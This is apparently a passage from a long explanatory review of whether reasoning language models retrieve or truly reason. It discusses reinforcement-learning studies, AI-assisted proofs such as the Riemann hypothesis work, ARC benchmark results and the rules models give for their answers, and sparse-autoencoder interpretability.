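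Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using a set-up much like DataAlchemy's letter strings. A model first learned string operations one at a time, under meaningless names. Then it practised applying one operation to the result of another, without seeing the definitions, and earned a reward only for the right final string. It learned to combine operations it had not combined in practice, and to nest them more deeply than in training. Neither practice on single operations nor ordinary supervised training on the same combinations had this effect. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle, provided the model already knew the puzzle's elementary steps.

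In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models trained to imitate worked examples solved almost no F2–F2 problems, even though they had seen F1 and F2 in several combinations. The contrast suggests that the training method matters, and that models failed to combine operations partly because their training didn't reward combining them. Yuan and colleagues also found that the base model caught up on easy combinations as the number of attempts grew, but fell further behind on deeply nested ones.

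Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to establish when each result holds. They trained models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when the model had already mastered them or when they were far too hard. This fits the fact that reinforcement learning needs both good and bad attempts to learn from.

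The training method also matters. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that a method like DeepSeek's tends to strengthen correct solutions that were already common and neglect rare ones. When they gave extra reward for rare correct solutions, performance at large $k$ improved. The dispute continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a reply to that of Yue and colleagues' paper. A curriculum orders the practice problems by difficulty, which is one way to keep them just beyond what the model can do as it improves.

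Both sides are probably right, but about different training runs. When a short run uses problems that the base model can already solve occasionally, it mostly makes the model more reliable, though the model sometimes loses rarer approaches. A long run on problems at the edge of the model's ability can teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, mainly by combining things it already knew. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their strongest systems, so outsiders can't compare those systems with their base models.

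### The unit distance problem

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a different kind of test because their solutions can't be in the training data, and a long proof can't be guessed the way a number below 1,000 might be. If reasoning models only retrieve, they should fail on these problems.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give at least $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$, and the exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive number, so the exponent does not fall towards 1. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the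 disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$.

The construction extends Erdős's. The points of his grid correspond to complex numbers $a + bi$ with whole-number $a$ and $b$. Two points are the right distance apart when their difference is a number of a certain size, so more numbers of that size give more pairs. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems called number fields. It also used an infinite sequence of increasingly complex fields instead of a single one, the step that Alon and colleagues single out as new. Mathematicians had already counted the relevant numbers in a fixed field. They had also built infinite sequences of the required kind and used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. Another step resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay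 Venkatesh had made for a different purpose.

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, explains why people had missed it. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Few people would meet all these conditions. Bloom was impressed, but a little less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample and a natural, though difficult, extension of the old construction.

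Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure how surprising a proof is. He considers the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $h$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^h + t$, because an expert without hints could try all $2^h$ possible lists. The hint "look for a counterexample" takes only one bit, but it was valuable in this case because hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, without hesitation.

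The model had very little outside help in this case. It generated the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming model. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, Sébastien Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. He also said that anyone can read the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI released a summary that two experts rewrote with Codex, so it is weak evidence about how the model came up with the idea.

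The unpolished original may be better evidence. The model used many prime numbers where one would do. A stronger theorem, already published, would have made this part easier, but the model used a weaker version of the argument behind it. A model that was only reproducing the nearest published text would more likely have used that theorem.

A later experiment, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), relied much more on surrounding software. It gave the same problem to many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the software passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft contained the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The result suggests that a weaker model can get much further when it makes repeated attempts and has a record of earlier ones, although the researchers already knew the answer and may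 have guided the run by accident.

### A counterexample in three variables

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that refutes the conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The paper also confirms the counterexample using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

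The counterexample is easier to check than to find. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why a blind search would have been very unlikely to find it. The determinant of a map of this degree can have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them must be zero, but the map's three polynomials have at most 120 coefficients each to adjust.

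Mathematicians later worked out a surprisingly simple reason why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same product. But if the factors change very slightly, each root moves only slightly, and anyone who knew roughly where the linear factor's root was can still pick it out. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs. The pairs of factors must also be restricted so that they form ordinary three-dimensional space. This can be done, although Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

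These ingredients are all standard algebra. Tao explains why the map works, but not how Claude found it. Claude may have seen this structure, or it may have searched through a well-chosen family of maps until one worked. Either way, roughly remembering something similar would not have been enough, because a slightly wrong coefficient would generally leave some of those 1,329 terms in place.

### October's 722 manuscripts

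On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, says each one solves a well-known open problem. This is somewhat overstated, since Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each.

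A success rate of nearly one in ten makes the release more informative than a single famous proof, which could be one lucky success among millions of failures. But a single prompt can trigger a great deal of computation, so the figure isn't a pass@1 in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of all the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

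The result that attracted the most attention concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that their real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1, but it already has most of the consequences. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts. According to experts who examined this one for Quanta Magazine, it connects old concepts in ways that nobody had noticed. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques it partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

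### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, made with an unreleased version of Claude. Unlike the unit distance disproof, this was a collaboration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, dates the steps of the proof from October 6, when OpenAI published an argument that the proof built on, to November 16. In the parts of the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there Claude did most of the technical work.

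Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, outlines the argument. The proof first uses number theory to establish an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes, which holds across whole ranges of arbitrarily large numbers. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, the sums would eventually exceed the bound, so there is no such zero. By a symmetry of the zeta function, any nontrivial zero with real part below ½ would have a partner with real part above ½, so there are none of those either. The last two steps are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound.

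Alpöge and Claude got the bound by adapting a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on an analogous problem about curves. His method shows that a curve has few points of some kind by building a function that vanishes several times over at each of them. A function of limited complexity can vanish only so many times, so there can't be many points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over, so the proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, a known device for carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another. Claude proposed that for a sum over numbers up to $X$ the chain should have about $\sqrt{X}$ links. Alpöge presents this as the line that will astonish other mathematicians. Mathematicians already knew theta lifts and Stepanov's method, but chaining so many lifts for this purpose was apparently new.

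The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's standard axioms, and checked them with a second, independently written program. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

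Human understanding of the proof is further behind. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several models, but it derives the crucial bound from thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the proof of a key arithmetic bound. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of machine-checked mathematics, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Any judgement of the proof's originality therefore has to be provisional.

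Zador made an early attempt at a judgement in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, using Claude to compare five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by people. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread over the equivalent of 12 of the 35 fields of mathematics on Zador's map, and 29% of the links between steps cross from one field to another, both the highest figures of the five. The method is crude, because it assigns steps to fields by the names of files and results, and Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician. But the results agree with what the experts say about the quasi-Riemann proof and the unit distance problem, that the models' advantage lies in combining distant parts of the literature.

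It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in using AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power. The case shows what a very good mathematician and a very strong model can do together in six weeks, so it is weaker evidence than the unit distance disproof of what a model can do alone.

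### What approximate retrieval still rules out

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval has to explain all of this. A reasoning model is a language model with more specialised training, which in his view adds no new mechanism. He doubts that such a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, because guessing the solution is much easier for a system trained this way. On his account, the network has absorbed an enormous number of written solutions, along with a record of how their parts resemble one another. Given a problem, it stitches together pieces that resemble solutions to similar problems. The trace only has to bring up the right pieces, whatever its words mean. His laboratory has tested this claim by corrupting traces.

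This hypothesis explains several things well. Models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check answers, and Kambhampati says these checks provide the training signal for better stitching. He also points out that ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean. The hypothesis also predicts that new results will consist of old ingredients, as mathematicians report of the unit distance disproof and the quasi-Riemann proof.

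Most human mathematics is also made from old ingredients, so the hypothesis has to specify how models combine them differently. The cases are evidence against its simpler versions. If a model needs a similar solution to retrieve from, it should have failed on the unit distance problem, because the closest texts were about codes, sphere packings and class groups. The texts about the problem itself mostly took the conjecture to be true, so a model that followed the prevailing opinion in its training data would have focused on trying to prove it. Outside checking can't explain the result either, if Bubeck is right that the model worked without Lean. Kambhampati doesn't claim that the hypothesis depends on such checking, since he is mainly interested in what models do by themselves.

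The Jacobian counterexample raises a different problem, because approximate retrieval should produce maps that almost work, and something has to turn an almost-right map into an exactly right one. If the model did this by calculating, at least part of what it did was not retrieval. If it tried many candidates and tested each one, it was searching. Zador compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, in which the computer looked through far more moves than a person could. Whether or not the comparison is fair to Claude, it illustrates how search, unlike retrieval, can find things that nobody stored.

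One could stretch the hypothesis to cover search as well, but it would then exclude nothing. Persiflage borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, and describes Alpöge as finding a book with a proof in it and taking it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a critic that this wording suggests too little agency. A library of every possible book contains no information about which ones are right, so finding a proof there depends entirely on choosing the right book. If stitching pieces together in any order and at any length counts as retrieval, then every proof is retrieved, including Stepanov's.

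An intermediate version worth testing is that a model can make new combinations, but only ones that an expert could reconstruct from a short list of hints. Gowers's measure makes this somewhat more precise. A model that can make 4,000 attempts can try every list of hints up to about 12 bits long, so a proof with a short list may need only wide knowledge, repeated attempts and a way to recognise success. On this view, a proof that needs a long list, or a concept that nobody has defined before, should remain out of reach. Gowers doesn't expect such a limit to last. In May he bet that models would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they looked.

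The Riemann proof may already be one of these. According to Zador, Tao still thought in October that the problem was beyond current AI. Yet the proof that appeared weeks later uses no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can tell. To find out whether the proof counts against the limited version of Kambhampati's hypothesis, mathematicians will need an account of it short enough to show what the hints would be, and a record of which hints came from Alpöge.

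## Abstraction: the right answer by the intended concept

Nobody can yet sum up the idea behind the Riemann proof in a few sentences, so it is hard to say what kind of thinking produced it. Small puzzles are easier to study when the rule behind them fits in one sentence, because researchers can ask a model for the rule as well as the answer and compare the model's rule with the one the designer intended.

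They need the rule because a score can understate or overstate ability. In Tower of Hanoi, small slips may lower a solver's score well below its competence. With abstraction puzzles, the usual worry is that a model scores well without the ability the designers wanted to measure.

### Puzzles with one intended rule

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours, and only an exact match counts as correct.

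Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different logic, so nobody should be able to prepare for it. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a sense of objects, basic shapes and small numbers, which children typically have before age four. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, not how much it already knows.

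But many rules fit any three examples. A solver has to prefer simple ones, and which rules are simple depends on how it describes the grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The designers meant these digits to be arbitrary labels, but "sort in ascending order" is a short and natural rule for a model that reads digits, while a person looking at coloured squares would probably not think of it.

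A puzzle discussed by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, shows what can happen. The input is a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule, which was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. These invented rows show how the two rules can agree:

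| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 4 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |

The top two rows alone can't show which rule a solver was using. The rules give different answers on the bottom row, which differs from the top row only in having two colours swapped. In the actual puzzle, Claude's rule happened to give the right answer.

### The rules behind the right answers

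Beger and colleagues studied how often this happens using ConceptARC, a collection of 480 ARC-style puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same vs. different". Its designers made the puzzles easy for people. They suit this study because each isolates a single concept that an annotator can look for in a rule.

The team gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both as text and as images, and asked for a rule and a finished grid. In some runs the models could also write and run Python code. For comparison, the team had answers from an earlier study in which people recruited online solved the same puzzles as images. These are the percentages of correct grids on one attempt, with the models on medium reasoning effort:

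| Solver | Text | Text and Python | Images | Images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | | | 73.0 | |

By score alone, o3 did better than people, at least when it received text. The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes: "correct-intended" if the rule matched the designers' concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples.

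One puzzle asks the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant described the rule in almost those words, and Claude described it as removing the "topmost and bottommost colored regions". Gemini sorted the shapes by number of cells, smallest first, broke ties by the lower colour code, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example. Suppose three shapes of equal size have the codes 2, 7 and 4 from top to bottom. Gemini's rule removes 2 and 4, which are the top and bottom shapes. If the middle shape were coded 1, the rule would remove 1 and 2 and leave the bottom shape. Gemini got the puzzle's test grid wrong because of this unintended rule. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the examples.

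The models often produced the right grid with an unintended rule. In the runs with text and Python, o3 produced 363 correct grids, and its rule was unintended or incorrect for about 27% of them. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. In their rules, people wrote more often about objects, shapes and lines, while the models wrote more often about cells, rows and values. Beger and colleagues call this word count preliminary because they chose which words to count after reading the rules.

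With images, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended concept. Using Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but a correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% and a correct grid for 5.8%. So the models sometimes recognised the concept but failed to draw the result. They often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 did much better when it could use image-processing code.

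### How fair is the comparison with people?

People saw coloured squares, so they could not have sorted the colours by their numeric codes. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. They reply that others had taken high scores on this text format as a sign of humanlike abstraction, and they dispute that inference. The reply is fair, but it narrows the result to the claim that a high score on text puzzles doesn't establish that a model uses the intended concepts. Nobody has tested whether people would use those concepts more often than models if given the same digits.

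The human data are also incomplete. The earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules that came with right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, which would be surprising, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resemble the classified rules, the figure is about 9%. So the difference between humans and o3 is probably real, but its exact size is unknown.

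Classifying rules takes judgement, too. To check how much, four annotators independently classified 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 84.8% on average. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about one half. A kappa of 0.70 is high enough to take a difference between 27% and 7% seriously, but not one between 27% and 24%.

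Another objection is that an unhumanlike rule may be fully general. Beger and colleagues don't count such rules as mistakes, and point out that in some sciences people want AI to find patterns humans miss. A rule is a shortcut only if it fails on other cases of the concept, and the study tried each rule on only one new grid. Rules that depend on colour codes would fail if somebody assigned the codes differently, but a rule about rows and cells might work on every grid the designer could have drawn. The 27% includes both kinds of rule, as well as rules that don't fit the examples at all, so the share of true shortcuts is lower.

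A model may also state a rule other than the one it used. The models gave their rules as part of the answer, and in over 90% of the cases the team examined, the stated rule produced the model's grid. This agreement is limited evidence that the model used the stated rule, because the intended and unintended rules produce the same grid on the puzzles in dispute. The model could also have found the grid first and then a rule to fit it. Experiments on the trace are needed to settle whether the stated rule is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

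When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the overall rates barely changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. So these models seem able to find the intended concepts, but not reliably from one attempt to the next. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer would do little to correct this inconsistency.

### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

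Beger and colleagues tested models from 2025, and scores on ARC itself have risen greatly since then. The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems for five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that most AI systems scored below 20% until 2024. An early version of o3 scored 88% at the end of that year.

Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. It kept the format but made the puzzles more complex, often requiring several rules to be combined. That should make shortcuts less useful, since a rule that fits by accident would have to produce every part of a more complicated grid correctly. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in 2026 scored 91.25% and four teams passed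 85%.

Both versions keep their official test puzzles secret so that a model can't memorise the answers, but that may no longer be enough. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's own colour codes. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues believe that models have in effect overfitted to the format, whether or not developers intended this, but they can't measure how much it helps. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models have overfitted to the usual number codes on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

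ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles of earlier versions with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score also depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported scores of 100% for people and below 1% for the best AI systems. An accidental rule is less likely to succeed in a game than in a grid puzzle, because each move tests the player's idea of how the game works, and the idea has to keep working from one level to the next.

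By November the leading models had nearly perfect scores on this version as well. The table combines percentages from ARC Prize's leaderboard with Faisal's figures for the organisation's standard setup:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, leaderboard | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
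| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 | |

The bottom two models solve about four in five of the harder grid puzzles and almost none of the games. This would be expected if their success on the puzzles came partly from familiarity with the format. But the games also require planning and memory, and the gap between the last two columns shows how much memory matters.

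In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score this way in July, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it kept its reasoning. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind, but not software built specifically for the benchmark. The low scores had partly reflected the model's loss of its earlier reasoning, so in this case its performance understated its competence.

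ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed account of how a model plays. With its reasoning retained, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That counts against blind trial and error, which would take many more moves. Astra wrote its notes in an algebra-like notation of its own. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records where the player is, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. Other notes list what each control does, or a sequence of moves still to make.

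These notes describe objects and mechanisms, which is closer to the intended concepts than sorting by colour code. But ARC Prize picked these examples and did not grade them the way Beger and colleagues graded rules. It also cautions that the games are closed systems with fixed mechanics and goals. Even so, Astra's efficiency would be hard to explain unless it had worked out something like the real rules of most games.

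Competition entries sometimes provide better evidence of the rule behind an answer, because they write it as a program. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and test programs that turn one grid into the other, before another component revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents test a hypothesis with a few moves and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, using an open model on modest hardware. A program that produced an answer shows the rule that was actually used, though that rule may not be the intended one. Researchers could check this by swapping the colour codes and running the program again, much as they have disguised block-stacking puzzles to see whether a model follows the structure or the names.

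### When more deliberation helps to find a rule

On ConceptARC, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy on text inputs from 68.3% to 77.1% and also improved the rules it gave. The extra effort made no real difference when o3 received the grids as images and couldn't use Python, presumably because more reasoning can't correct a misread grid.

Models can sometimes reach the right answer without long deliberation. Chollet and colleagues mention one ARC puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while the more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. On harder puzzles, extra work can help if it includes checking. Software from the company Poetiq, which has a model repeatedly propose and refine solutions, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

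ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much depends on what happens to the reasoning afterwards. These are its percentages on ARC-AGI-3 at different effort settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

In the standard setup, a little reasoning was worse than none, but a lot was much better. When the model could build on its earlier work, the effort setting hardly mattered. Finding the rules of a game takes many moves, so a model that keeps track of what it has tried may not need much reasoning before each one. Astra also reportedly does some of its work without writing it out, so it may still do extra computation when the setting is "none".

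The strongest evidence that deliberation can hurt performance comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave models records of play from modified versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were normal or close to it, while others were hidden exceptions, such as a poker rule that five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. Most models scored over 90% on the normal rules. On the hidden ones, four reasoning models consistently did worse than four models without reasoning training. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

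In the poker example, GPT-4o suspected a pattern based on primes. After more than two and a half minutes of reasoning, o3 decided that the hand with more different ranks wins. A single ordinary hand in which a pair beats a high card would refute this, so o3 had not tested its idea properly. When the researchers structured its reasoning and limited the output to 1,000 tokens, o3 proposed a rule about primes but left out that they must be consecutive.

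Jin and colleagues explain such failures with a model in which each step of reasoning moves the current belief towards or away from the truth. If $e_k$ is the error after step $k$, then

$$e_k = (1 - \gamma_k \alpha_k)\, e_{k-1} - \gamma_k \varepsilon_k$$

$\alpha_k$ measures how well the question asked at that step bears on the problem, $\gamma_k$ is how far the belief moves in response to the answer, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise in the answer. A well-chosen question reduces the error, while a misleading one, which has a negative $\alpha_k$, increases it. They derive from this that the expected error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer, so there is a length that minimizes it.

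The equation alone doesn't produce that rise. If all steps are equally good, the expected squared error shrinks by a constant factor at each step and gains a constant amount of noise. Starting from 10, with a factor of one half and noise of 1, it goes 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on towards 2, without ever rising. Longer reasoning does harm only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, for instance because the model is elaborating a bad hypothesis. That fits the poker example well, but it means that length matters only if it brings more poor steps.

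The experiment also compared poorly matched models. The version of DeepSeek-R1 had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and Grok-3 Mini stood in for a reasoning version of Grok-2. Some of the difference in results may therefore be due to size. This doesn't obviously apply to o3 and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o also judged whether each rule was right, including its own. The results are a good reason not to assume that deliberation always helps with finding rules. They are weak evidence about current models, which have since done very well on games whose rules they weren't told.

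### Training a model to write the abstract problem

All these tests leave the model free to choose its own description of the problem. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, instead trained small models to write an abstract version of a school mathematics problem before solving it. In the problem about Nadia's rolls, the 4 trays become in0, the 12 rolls on each become in1, and the 30 she sells become in2. The model then has to produce something like this:

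$$\text{out0} = \text{in0} \times \text{in1}, \qquad \text{out1} = \text{out0} - \text{in2}$$

An equation solver puts the numbers back in and calculates 18. The same two lines work for candles, 7 trays of 15, and the water tank. The lines don't need to include a remark that five rolls were smaller.

To create training examples, a larger model rewrote existing solutions in this form, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Imitating the examples was not enough, since the models often wrote abstractions that didn't match a new problem. So Gao and colleagues added reinforcement learning with two rewards. One was for a right final answer. The other measured how close the model's abstraction was to the reference version:

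$$r = r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)$$

This reward treats the two abstractions as lists of symbols, where $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and $L$ is the length of the longer list. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, it depends on how the model got to its answer. But it is a crude measure. The two lines about the rolls contain 11 symbols, counting the separator. Wrongly writing + instead of × changes one symbol and earns 91% of the reward for closeness. Writing in1 × in0 changes two and earns only 82%, although it is as correct as in0 × in1. The reward for the right answer has to compensate for this.

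The method nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by changing the numbers in school problems, and it considerably reduced the drop caused by adding irrelevant details. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues found that such fragility mostly affects small models anyway.

The improvement may not come entirely from better abstraction. A model with 70 billion parameters picked out the relevant quantities and replaced them with symbols, so the small model started from a problem that was already partly abstract. The equation solver also prevented arithmetic errors. The gains on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, are harder to explain this way, since many of those tasks have no quantities to label or equations to solve. These gains suggest that the training changed how the models approach problems, beyond teaching them a notation for school arithmetic.

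## What the network represents while it reasons

AbstRaL taught small models to write "in0 × in1" whether a problem was about rolls or water. An ordinary reasoning model writes about rolls or water, but its network could still represent the two problems in a similar way. Researchers can check this in any model they can download by recording the numbers its network computes while it writes its trace.

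### Activations, features and steering

A network processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for the token, called activations, and passes on an updated list. A very small model may have 4 layers and 256 numbers in each list, while a large one has dozens of layers and thousands of numbers. The activations for a word also depend on the text before it, so "bank" gets different ones after "river" than after "savings".

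Such a list defines an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. To compare two arrows, researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space, but a single activation usually mixes many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull them apart. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation $h$ as a sum of only a few of them. Its training minimises

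$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

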